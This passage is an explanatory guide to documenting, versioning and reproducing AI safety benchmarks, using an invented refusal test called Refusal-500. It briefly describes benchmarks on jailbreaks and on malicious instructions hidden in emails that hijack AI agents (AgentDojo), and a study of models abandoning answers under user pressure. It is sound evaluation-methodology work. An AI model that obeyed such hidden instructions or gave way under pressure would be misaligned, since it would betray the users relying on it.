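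*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but their accounts of single tests generally met far fewer. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would change the developer's conclusion.

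These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The companies were among the more open, since others had published too little to compare.

The study gives an example of how one missing detail can mislead readers. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models must find faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report described the answer format but did not mention that the easier version might not distinguish the two models.

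### A card for the judge model

The second example card in Mitchell and colleagues' paper describes Perspective API's classifier, which is similar to a judge model and estimates how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. If a benchmark had used version 1 as its judge, its verdicts on answers about gay people would have been less reliable than its other verdicts. The card also lists fully automated moderation as a use to avoid.

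If the university group trained its own judge for Refusal-500 and released it, the judge would need a model card too. The card should name the base model and describe the training data, including which models wrote the example answers and who labelled them. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders identified answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably. Anyone planning to test a model from the judge's family should know about this possible bias in advance.

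The card also has to report how well the judge agrees with people. According to the group's dataset card, the judge got six answers wrong in a hand check of 200, which is 97% agreement. The figures below give a respectable Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but the breakdown is less reassuring.

| Answers in the hand check | Human graders' verdict | Judge's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 32 harmful | 5 missed | 15.6% |
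| All areas | 168 refusals | 1 marked as harmful | 0.6% |
| Illegal goods only | 8 harmful | 4 missed | 50% |
| The other four areas | 24 harmful | 1 missed | 4.2% |

This judge rarely flags harmless answers as harmful, but it misses about one in six harmful answers overall and half of the harmful answers about illegal goods. These errors distort the benchmark's score. The 50% miss rate for illegal goods is based on only eight answers, so the group should have people grade more answers in that area before anyone relies on it.

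The group chooses the licence for its own judge, but if it started from someone else's open-weight model, that model's licence may limit what the group and its users can do. The card should give both licences.

When the judge is a commercial model, its developer writes the model card and the group can't add to it. The group can still publish a short card describing how it uses the model. The card should include the model version, the grading instructions, the number of verdicts per answer, the method of combining them and the results of the hand check.

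### The fields of a safety score

Suppose the group tests a second model, and it gives harmful answers to 10 of the 500 requests. The result record for the run could look like this, with all details invented.

| Field | Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Model B, version of 3 August 2026, the same one that customers use | A developer can replace the model behind a product name at any time |
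| System prompt | None | These standing instructions can make a model stricter or more compliant |
| Tools | None, and no web search | A model with search may find an answer that it doesn't know |
| Safeguards | The developer's input and output filters on; no attempt to bypass them | The refusal may come from the filter |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,000 tokens, reasoning mode on | Temperature controls how random the answers are, and a low token limit can cut an answer off before it becomes harmful |
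| Attempts | One per request | More attempts give the model more chances to fail |
| Judge | Version, grading instructions and a link to the judge's card | Another judge may reach different verdicts |
| Item count | All 500 requests, with the dataset revision | Leaving out failed or difficult items can change the score |
| Result and error | 10 harmful answers, 2.0%; 95% Wilson interval 1.1% to 3.6% | A small difference between two models may be chance |

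The number of attempts per request is easy to overlook, but it affects the score. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer on each independent attempt, ten attempts produce at least one harmful answer 18% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real models may fail often on a few requests and never on the others. Even so, scores from one attempt and scores from the worst of ten belong in separate columns.

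The last row needs some arithmetic. The 500 requests stand for a much larger number of similar requests that the group could have written, and another 500 would probably have given a slightly different count. With p as the observed share, n as the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.02 and n = 500, this comes to (0.0238 ± 0.0129) / 1.0077, or about 1.1% to 3.6%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to almost twice the reported 2.0%.

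The better-known textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.8% to 3.2% here. It works badly for rare events, which safety tests usually count. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 requests, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 500 requests can't rule out a low rate of harmful answers. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 0.8%.

Breaking results down quickly widens the intervals. If all ten harmful answers concerned fraud, the rate in that area is 10% and the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. For the judge's four misses in eight, it runs from 22% to 78%. Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because sending every request five times gives 2,500 answers but still only 500 different requests. The group therefore shouldn't use 2,500 as n in the formula. The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, which the record has to cover separately.

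### Community Evals on Hugging Face

Hugging Face launched Community Evals, a system for storing results, in February 2026 and still describes it as a work in progress. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the benchmark's owner first adds a file called `eval.yaml` to the dataset repository. The file describes how to run the test, in a format based on Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The Hub checks the file when the owner uploads it. During the beta phase, the owner must also ask Hugging Face to add the dataset to a list of approved benchmarks. The dataset's page then gets a "Benchmark" tag and a leaderboard.

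The scores themselves are in the models' repositories, in a folder called `.eval_results`. If Model B were on the Hub, its developer could add this file:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: example-group/refusal-500
    task_id: direct_requests
    revision: <dataset commit>
  value: 98.0
  date: "2026-09-14"
  source:
    url: <address of the full result record>
    name: Full record
  notes: "no tools, no system prompt, filters on"
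```

The Hub displays the score on the model's page and copies it to the benchmark's leaderboard. Only the dataset, the task and the value are required. A developer could delete everything from the date downwards and still have a valid file, but readers would then not know whether the filters were on. Most of the information that a safety score needs has to go in the free-text notes or the linked record.

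Someone who doesn't own the model can submit a score through a pull request, which is a proposed change to another person's repository. By Hugging Face's definition, the score carries the label "community" only while the request is open. After the owner accepts the change, a reader may have to check the repository's history to learn that the score came from an outsider. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* notes that Git records who added or changed each result, and when.

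Model owners can also close pull requests and hide results on their own pages. This protects them from false or malicious scores, but it also lets them hide accurate but unflattering ones. This is a bigger problem for safety benchmarks, where unflattering results matter most, so outside testers should keep a copy of their results somewhere the model's owner doesn't control.

Two further labels mark scores that link to a benchmark leaderboard or to an outside source, such as evaluation logs. The "verified" label requires a valid cryptographic token, which shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI. The token is useful evidence that nobody simply typed in the score. It doesn't show that the settings were sensible, that the judge was accurate or that the benchmark measures safety. The published condition for the label also doesn't require an independent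 tester.

Community Evals has been of little use for safety benchmarks so far. InfoQ names three initial benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE, which all test knowledge and reasoning. A proprietary model usually has no repository on the Hub, so it has no folder where a developer or an outsider could put its scores.

Kaggle runs the models itself, including proprietary ones. It also stores the exact outputs and interactions, as Aaron and Risdal explain, so a reader with access to them can check individual verdicts by the judge. On Hugging Face, a score can appear without the model's answers unless the submitter links to them. However, Hugging Face accepts results from tests run elsewhere, and its pull requests let others publicly dispute a score.

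### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, which also began in February 2026, is a common format for result records and a public database of them. The EvalEval Coalition runs it, and researchers from IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead the work. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) motivate the project with an old discrepancy in the scores of Meta's LLaMA 65B. People had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, because they used different harnesses.

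Each record is a JSON file about one run. It identifies the source of the result and whether the tester was the model's developer or independent. It also lists the model, how the tester accessed it, the generation settings and the scores. Every score comes with its scale and a field called `lower_is_better`. This field is useful because a score of 2.0 on Refusal-500 is excellent if it means the percentage of harmful answers but terrible if it means the percentage of refusals. A second, optional file holds each prompt, answer and verdict.

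The second file can expose errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, and compared the results item by item. In the official records for one reasoning test, the Pythia model's answers were empty and had scored zero. The same fault would make the model look safer in a refusal test that counts empty answers as refusals.

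The database accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. Contributors can't overwrite a record once it has been accepted, so they fix errors by submitting an explicit correction or retraction. When two results conflict, both stay visible.

Batzner and colleagues counted 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats in May 2026. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of results at about 230,000 and the cost of reproducing them at up to $370,000. None of the 25 benchmarks that appear most often in the database is mainly a safety test.

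Results in the collection also rarely include the conditions of the run. The service or platform that ran the model is missing or unknown for 98% of them. That figure depends heavily on alphaXiv, a website about research papers, which supplied 71% of the results. Some of the missing details may be in the papers themselves. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, the average format still recorded the platform for only 27% of results and the temperature for 23%.

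The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that turns these records into Community Evals files, each with a link back to the full record. The converter first checks for an existing score for the same model and task, and flags any conflict. So far it handles the three benchmarks that InfoQ names and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A group with a safety benchmark would have to write the short Community Evals file by hand.

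EvalEval also has a "verified" mark, which readers could easily mistake for Hugging Face's. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, EvalEval's mark means that the data came through the organisation's own Hugging Face account. A developer can therefore earn it for a score it calculated privately, while Hugging Face's label depends on where the test ran.

The coalition also displays the records as Evaluation Cards, which add information about the model and the benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests that developers use the completeness score on these cards to find gaps in a report before publishing it.

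### How much developers report

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. They found that most models with substantial downloads had a card, but how informative the cards were varied greatly. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Developers may therefore have a selfish reason to write a card, though not necessarily to mention a model's dangers in it.

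Model cards have since become common but remain short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1,247,149 of them, covering 67% of the models on the Hugging Face Hub, with a median length of about 238 words. Few authors could fit a useful account of a safety test into that length along with everything else a card covers.

Counting section headings overstates how many model cards report risks. *RiskRAG* (2025) found that about 64,000 of 450,000 cards had a section on risks in July 2024, which is the 14% behind the criticism of box-ticking in dataset cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined what appear to be the same sections and found no substantive information on risks in 54,448 of 64,116. That leaves fewer than 10,000 cards with such information, or roughly 2% of the 450,000. In a 2022 snapshot, only 367 of 4,546 risk sections lacked it, so about nine-tenths of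 the growth between the two snapshots came from sections without substantive information.

The newest estimates of how many model cards address safety range from 10% to 75%, mainly because researchers counted different things. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific content, which the researchers identified by searching for keywords. A card with one sentence of warning and no test results can match such a search. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found safety evaluations in about 65% of a sample of 100 cards, but they were often superficial.

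At the low end, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models and found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of them. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains. The paper also found no model with a statement of intended use, although many cards have a section with that title. The 9.76% therefore probably reflects what a program can extract more than what developers have written.

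*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports an audit of the public cards for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Their makers may well have safeguards and internal tests, but without a card or a result record, customers can't compare those safeguards with Sora's, and outside testers have no published scores to check.

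## Versions: knowing which benchmark was run

The result record for Model B identifies the dataset revision because the files named "Refusal-500" can change over time. The group might fix a typo, remove a near-duplicate or switch to a new judge model without changing the name. Anyone comparing two Refusal-500 scores needs to know whether a change between the runs could have affected the results.

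### When two copies count as the same test

It is more useful to treat two copies of a benchmark as the same test if a given model would get the same score on both, apart from chance, than to compare only the files. A copy saved with different line endings is a different file but the same test. Two teams with identical copies of the 500 requests are running different tests if one counts an empty answer as a refusal and the other sends the request again.

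The UK AI Security Institute applies a version of this rule to Inspect Evals, its library of more than 200 ready-made tests. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a label with a number and a letter, such as 2-A for the library's version of MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The number goes up after any change that could make results incomparable, such as a new prompt, an edited dataset or a bug fix that affects scores. The letter goes up when a change, such as renaming an option, could break other people's commands but leaves scores comparable.

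Someone still has to decide whether a change could affect scores, and even a change that looks minor can. StrongREJECT is a jailbreak test in which a judge model grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The changelog for Inspect Evals' version of *StrongREJECT* records a February 2026 fix to how the software chose a judge when the user had not named one. The maintainers numbered the fixed version 1.0.1, which under the older three-part numbering usually signals a minor repair, even though a different judge can change the grade given to any answer.

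### What has to stay fixed

A score on Refusal-500 depends on the requests, the labels, the scoring code, the harness, the judge model and the model being tested. The labels need their own version because the group can correct a clause number or a risk area without changing the text of a request.

ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests of general problem-solving, records changes to scoring separately from changes to test items. In its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the scoring section of the 14 April entry records that the human baseline changed from the second-best player on each level to the median player. A separate section lists the games that changed, each with its old and new identifiers. Readers can therefore see why the same performance could earn a different score after the update.

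Errors in scoring code can also make a model look safer than it is. AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, tests whether malicious instructions hidden in emails or other data can hijack an AI agent. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, one of its checks could record an attack as failed even when the model had carried it out, until the developers fixed it. The developers also number the benchmark separately from the software, so adding support for another model doesn't change the benchmark's version number. Version numbers typed by hand can still be wrong, however, and the same list has two releases called v0.1.22, followed by v1.1.23 and then v0.1.24.

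The harness usually changes fastest. The UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) on 25 September and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November. Inspect AI, the software underneath the library, has its own versions. The institute lists a fix in Inspect AI for long Gemini answers that had stopped at an output cap. If a harness cuts off an answer before the harmful part, the judge may mark it as harmless. Changes to other software that the harness depends on can also affect another team's attempt to repeat a run.

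### Commits, checksums and DOIs

Git calculates each commit identifier on Hugging Face from the contents and history of the files. A user who loads a dataset without naming a revision gets the latest files. To get the files behind a published score, the user adds the identifier:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset

requests = load_dataset(
    "example-group/refusal-500",
    "weapons",
    revision="<full commit identifier>",
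)
```

An owner can also attach a tag, a readable name such as "v1.0", to a commit. Tags are easier to cite but less reliable. StackOne lists deleting a tag among the Hub's operations, and the owner can then reuse the name for a different commit. A paper should therefore give the commit as well. If the owner deletes the repository, readers can't use the tag or the commit identifier to retrieve the files from the Hub.

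Kaggle numbers the versions of a dataset 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users can specify a version in the download command. The number is easy to read, but users can't use it to verify a file's contents, and an owner can delete old versions.

Users can check a file's contents with a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single letter produces a completely different code, so the group can use checksums to confirm that its Kaggle and Hugging Face copies are identical. A checksum can't show what changed or whether the labels are right. The group should print the checksum in the paper as well as beside the file, because anyone who can replace the file on the host can probably replace the checksum there too. Owners of private test items can also publish a checksum so that outsiders can see whether the items changed between two rounds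 of testing.

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent reference like those journals give to papers. Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* (2022) announced that owners could generate one from a repository's settings. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains that a DOI is tied to information about the dataset, including its address, version and creation date. BOINC AI's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, an older copy of this documentation under another brand, also mentions a lock on deleting the repository, renaming it or changing its visibility.

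The lock helps readers, but it could get in the way if the group discovers that one request contains a working attack, when it may want to hide the repository within minutes. In the forum thread *Locked by DOI model*, meganariley (2024) offered to help a user with a locked model and asked them to email Hugging Face. The group should therefore finish its search for hazardous content before it generates a DOI. A DOI also does not keep a commercial judge model available. If the judge's owner retires it, the 500 requests remain citable but nobody can repeat the verdicts.

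A changelog, a dated list of changes in plain language, records why the group changed something, which these identifiers do not. Inspect Evals requires one whenever a test's version goes up.

### A version record for Refusal-500

The record for Model B's run could contain the following entries, all invented.

| Part | Version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1-A, with a DOI | A reader cites the name without the version |
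| Requests | Dataset commit, and a SHA-256 checksum for each of the five files | The owner deletes the repository |
| Labels | Harm policy 1.2, and a checksum for the label file | The labels are wrong |
| Scoring code | GitHub commit | The code depends on other software that has changed |
| Harness | Release 0.4.1 and its commit | The model's API changes and the old harness stops working |
| Judge model | Commercial model, version of 12 May 2026, with grading instructions 3 | The owner retires the model |
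| Model under test | Model B, version of 3 August 2026 | The developer changes a filter around the model and keeps the version name |

The group can define 1-A to cover every row except the last. A leaderboard then needs only "Refusal-500, 1-A" at the top and an exact model version in each row. If the judge's owner retires the judge, the group has to choose another and move to 2-A, even though the requests haven't changed.

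### Twelve mislabelled requests

Suppose the group has scored 30 models when a lawyer writes to its corrections mailbox to point out that 12 of the 100 requests about illegal goods concern things that were lawful in England on the date in the harm policy. These errors are unsurprising, because the reviewers' kappa in this area was only 0.20.

The model that scored 86% had refused 85 of those 100 requests and answered 15. If its 15 answers include all 12 lawful requests, removing those 12 raises its refusal rate for illegal goods from 85% to 85/88, or 96.6%, and its total from 430/500 to 430/488, or 88.1%. A rival that refused 434 requests, including all 12 lawful ones, would fall from 86.8% to 422/488, or 86.5%, because the old labels counted those 12 refusals as correct. The rival would then rank below the first model instead of above it.

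Removing 12 requests can change the gap between two models by at most 12 refusals, so models that were more than 12 refusals apart keep their order. The rate of harmful answers can still change by a large proportion for the safest models. If six of Model B's ten harmful answers were responses to mislabelled requests, its rate drops from 2.0% to 0.8%.

The group could delete the 12 rows and tell nobody. The leaderboard would then mix new scores out of 488 with old scores out of 500. Hugging Face's commit history would show the deletion, but readers of the leaderboard would have no reason to check it. Quietly recalculating the old scores would make the leaderboard consistent, but a paper that had correctly quoted 86.0% would then look wrong.

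A new version with all 30 models rescored is much better, and the work involved depends on the repair. If the group removes the 12 requests and has kept the models' answers, a program can recalculate every score in minutes without running a model. If the group writes 12 replacements, it has to collect 360 new answers from the 30 models, compared with 15,000 in a full rerun. Some of the models may no longer be available, and the harness and settings have to match the original run.

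When a correction requires new runs, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends running either the older models on the new version or new models on the old one, but warns that both can be expensive. Its example is MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, which went from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026 when the maintainers raised a time limit to six minutes. If a newer model scores higher on 4-B than an older model did on 3-A, the extra time may be the reason.

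The third option is to close the old leaderboard and open a new one beside it. This takes little work, and models that are no longer available keep their scores. But developers can quote whichever table makes their model look better, and readers can't compare models across the two tables unless some models appear in both. According to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), Google updated Android Bench, a test of programming for Android, on 8 July 2026 and archived several older models the same day.

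Testing a few models on the old and new versions of a benchmark shows how much a correction matters. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports such a comparison after a fix to a flaw in the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It found very similar performance on both versions, so the earlier results are probably valid. It still recommends the new version because future models might exploit the flaw in the old one.

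In the case of the 12 requests, the group should remove them, rescore everything from the saved answers and keep the old table online as a closed record. A model whose answers nobody saved stays in the old table only. The changelog entry could be this short:

```text
2-A, 2 November 2026
- Removed 12 requests about illegal goods that the harm policy does not
  forbid. List and reasons in removed.csv. 488 requests remain.
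- Rescored the saved answers of all 30 models. Ran no model again.
- Scores moved by -0.3 to +2.1 points. Two pairs of models changed places.
- Version 1-A and its leaderboard stay online, closed to new results.
```

### How large real corrections have been

Twelve errors in 500 is low compared with some well-known benchmarks. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests advanced mathematics, and the SWE-bench tests measure programming. These benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, but a wrong answer key distorts the score on any test. OpenAI also uses capability results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

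Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has a three-sentence changelog entry for 12 June 2026. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, and the entry links to version 1. When Epoch ran version 2 on a selection of notable models, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

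OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing it. In 2024 it had paid for three expert reviews of each of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had flaws such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the full set even if all the others were sound. Flawed items are concentrated among those that good models fail, so the Refusal-500 group could start its audit with the requests that the strictest models answered.

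OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review using AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers found 249. People can evidently disagree about what counts as broken, so a changelog should record the rule and who applied it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit in which 15–24% of cases were unsolvable. The post's author raised the problem in the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

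Safety benchmarks have also needed corrections of this size. CVE-Bench measures whether AI agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the old grading accepted some shortcuts as successful attacks. Stricter grading of nine tasks cut agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

SORRY-Bench (2025), a refusal test, has one of the clearer revision notes. Its March 2025 version is in a new repository with the date in its name. This version drops the "Impersonation" category, leaving 440 requests in 44 categories, for two reasons. The first, that the category's definition was ambiguous, is a good one. The second, that most models more or less complied with such requests, is weaker, because a refusal test should keep harmful requests that models fail to refuse. Since the reasons are published, users who disagree can add the category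 back.

### Stable tests and new attacks

A fixed test lets readers compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. But people keep inventing jailbreaks, and developers train their models against the known ones. After two years, a high score on a fixed test may mean only that the model resists old attacks. If the maintainers replace the attacks every year, a lower score could come from a weaker model or from stronger attacks.

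One solution is to keep the tasks fixed and let the attacks change. Invariant Labs describes AgentDojo as "not a static benchmark but rather a flexible framework". It has 97 tasks and a set of goals for the attacker, but no fixed wording for the attacks, so testers can try a new technique on the same tasks. Anyone reporting an AgentDojo score therefore needs to name the attack as well as the benchmark version. SORRY-Bench stores its 440 basic requests in one file and each of 20 rewritten forms, such as slang, Morse code or a translation, in a separate file. Its developers could add another form without changing any existing score.

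Refusal-500 could follow the same plan, with its direct requests as a fixed core and a new, dated jailbreak set each year. The group would publish the two scores separately and run a few older models on each new set. Suppose an older model refused 90% of the 2026 jailbreaks but refuses only 60% of the 2027 set. A new model that refuses 75% of the 2027 set is an improvement on the older model, even though 75% is lower than the older model's 2026 score. Some of the older models should be open-weight, because the group can keep their files, whereas a company may withdraw a commercial model.

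### Retirement notices and old copies

The owner of a benchmark may decide that it isn't worth repairing. The page for Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard based on 1,000 human-written prompts, is marked "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". Readers can tell from the date that the ranking is no longer current. A fuller notice would also include the reason, any replacement, and whether the old scores are still valid. They are if the test has only become too easy, but not if the answer key was faulty.

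Many benchmarks may fall out of use without an announcement. Solanke classes 137 of 195 safety benchmarks as having stale GitHub repositories, and argues that maintenance should count as part of a benchmark's quality. A dated line such as "checked in October 2026, no known errors" would help users tell a finished test from an abandoned one.

Even when the owner updates a benchmark properly, copies elsewhere stay at the old version. The *SORRY-Bench* entry in Stanford AIMS's research database lists 450 items, which matches the 440 current requests plus the ten in the category the makers removed. SORRY-Bench's licence forbids users to pass on copies, but that doesn't update existing ones. A DOI can also preserve an old version. The catalogue entry *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2024) has its own DOI and dates from December 2024, a month before the makers released the corrected multiple-choice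 questions.

Some copies differ from the original by design. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, from the US government's AI Safety Institute, fixes bugs in AgentDojo, drops some low-quality tasks and adds new attacks that try to steal data in bulk. Its description lists these differences, but "AgentDojo" in a results table could now mean either test. Software that downloads a benchmark automatically should name the version too, as the documentation of PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, does for the March 2025 SORRY-Bench. People who find a copy with no stated version can count the items and compare the checksum with the owner's before they run it.

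## Reproducibility: whether another team gets the same result

The version record for Refusal-500 lets a second team find the exact files, harness and judge model behind Model B's 10 harmful answers in 500. The team may still not get the same result. The code may not start, the model may answer differently between runs, or the team may have to replace a retired judge with one that grades more strictly.

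### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again under the same conditions. It is reproducible if another team gets it, within the stated error, using the released materials. It is replicable if another team reaches the same conclusion with its own materials, such as 500 new requests and a different judge. Some fields swap the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable", so a paper that uses either word should define it.

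Repeated runs show how much a score varies when the setup stays the same. Model B ran at temperature 0.7, so its answers differ between runs. Suppose the group runs the whole test five times and counts 10, 8, 11, 9 and 12 harmful answers. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so a sixth run should give between about 5 and 15, with 95% confidence. A second team that counts 13 has reproduced the result, but one that counts 19 has probably changed something. The Wilson interval in the result record is unsuitable for this comparison because it allows for different requests, and both teams used the same ones.

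Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, doesn't always make a run repeatable. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that abandon an answer when a user objects, the analysis program went through the questions in a different order each time it started. This moved some statistical thresholds by up to 0.02 even with a fixed seed. The researchers solved the problem by sorting the questions first.

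Whether a safety claim needs reproduction or replication depends on how broad it is. "Model B gave harmful answers to 10 of these 500 requests" describes one test, so reproducing the result is enough. "Model B rarely helps with fraud" also covers requests outside the test, so it needs replication. Rerunning the released files can't support the broader claim, because every rerun would repeat the files' mistakes, such as the 12 mislabelled requests about illegal goods. A developer who says that a model is safe enough to release is making the broader kind of claim.

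Replication is hard to judge from existing benchmarks because few of them measure the same thing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks to see whether they ranked the models alike. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and averages about 0.25 for four random rankings. The four benchmarks scored 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement. But they covered three different risks (carrying out harmful tasks, obeying malicious instructions hidden in data, and breaking rules to reach a goal), and a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another, so the result doesn't mean that the benchmarks failed to replicate one another. It does undermine general claims about "agent safety" that rest on a single benchmark.

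Benchmarks for the same risk can use the same metric name for different measurements. Solanke found that "attack success rate" counts every successful jailbreak in some benchmarks and only distinct strategies in others, so two teams could publish the same percentage without having replicated each other's results.

### Whether the code runs at all

Before a second team can compare scores, it has to get the software running. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how easy that is for safety benchmarks. They looked for every paper between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024 that introduced a benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions) or hallucination (false statements that sound correct). They found 31, of which 27 had a public repository. For comparison, they collected 382 papers on the same topics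 that did not introduce a benchmark.

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently installed each benchmark on a server with four A100 graphics processors. They followed the README and tried to run the example scripts. If a benchmark still didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging, they marked it as not runnable. When their outcomes differed, the study used the better one. The testing took more than 220 person-hours.

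The counts in this table follow from the study's percentages.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Example scripts ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Example scripts ran after the testers changed something | 9 | 29% |
| Example scripts did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No public code to run | 7 | 23% |

Chu and colleagues also state that 61% of the repositories need modifications, but that figure combines the last three rows, including papers with no code. The code worked as published for half of the 24 papers that included it. That is better than the 61% suggests, but still poor for software that other people use to check safety claims.

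The documentation had more gaps than the code. Only 16% of the papers had a flawless installation guide, with every necessary version number. Another 13% had a guide that worked but left out versions, and 45% had a faulty one. Of all the papers, 61% included a guide to the data. Only two (6%) had ethical guidance in the repository, although most discussed ethics in the paper itself. JailbreakBench, a widely cited test whose files include successful jailbreak responses, had no such guidance there.

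Mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine caused most of the problems. Even when a benchmark ran, it took about two hours on average to get from a fresh copy to a finished example. Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 researchers with experience in the field, and 32 said they typically spend less than two hours deciding whether a repository is usable, so some would presumably give up on a benchmark that works.

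### One library, two repairs

Most benchmark code relies on other people's software (its dependencies) and can stop working when that software changes. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library. Version 1.0.0 of that library replaced the command for sending a message to a chat model, so code written for the old version fails with the new one.

Six of the 21 repositories had dependency faults. Four used the old command without specifying which version of the library they needed. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work. To repair such faults, one tester rewrote the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote a compatibility layer or altered the library itself. Both testers' repairs worked, but they produced slightly different harnesses, and nothing in the published benchmark recorded the difference.

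Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs led to different scores. They cite user reports that different versions of the library can return significantly different responses to the same prompt and seed. A repair could change a refusal score if it made failed requests return empty answers and the scoring code counted those as refusals.

For the four repositories with only the old command, one line in the requirements file, such as `openai==0.28`, would have told users which version to install. The study's checklist for benchmark authors starts with fixing the version of every critical dependency in this way. Authors should also do the following:

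- provide a small example that runs in a reasonable time with those versions
- state the Python version, give installation steps and avoid file paths that exist only on their own computers
- describe the data format and any preprocessing, with sample data
- put warnings and rules for responsible use in any repository with harmful content
- check from time to time that everything still works, and consider supplying a container, which packages a program with the software it needs.

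Only one of the benchmarks in the study included a container. The checklist is sensible and mostly easy to follow, but a benchmark could meet every item on it and still produce a wrong score.

### Popular benchmarks and working code

The study by Chu and colleagues offers only weak evidence that researchers avoid broken benchmarks. It compared papers by citation density, the average number of citations per day since release. Papers whose code ran unmodified had a higher density than papers without accessible code (p = 0.005), but papers whose code needed changes did not differ significantly from papers without accessible code. The study also found no significant difference when it compared working and faulty code directly.

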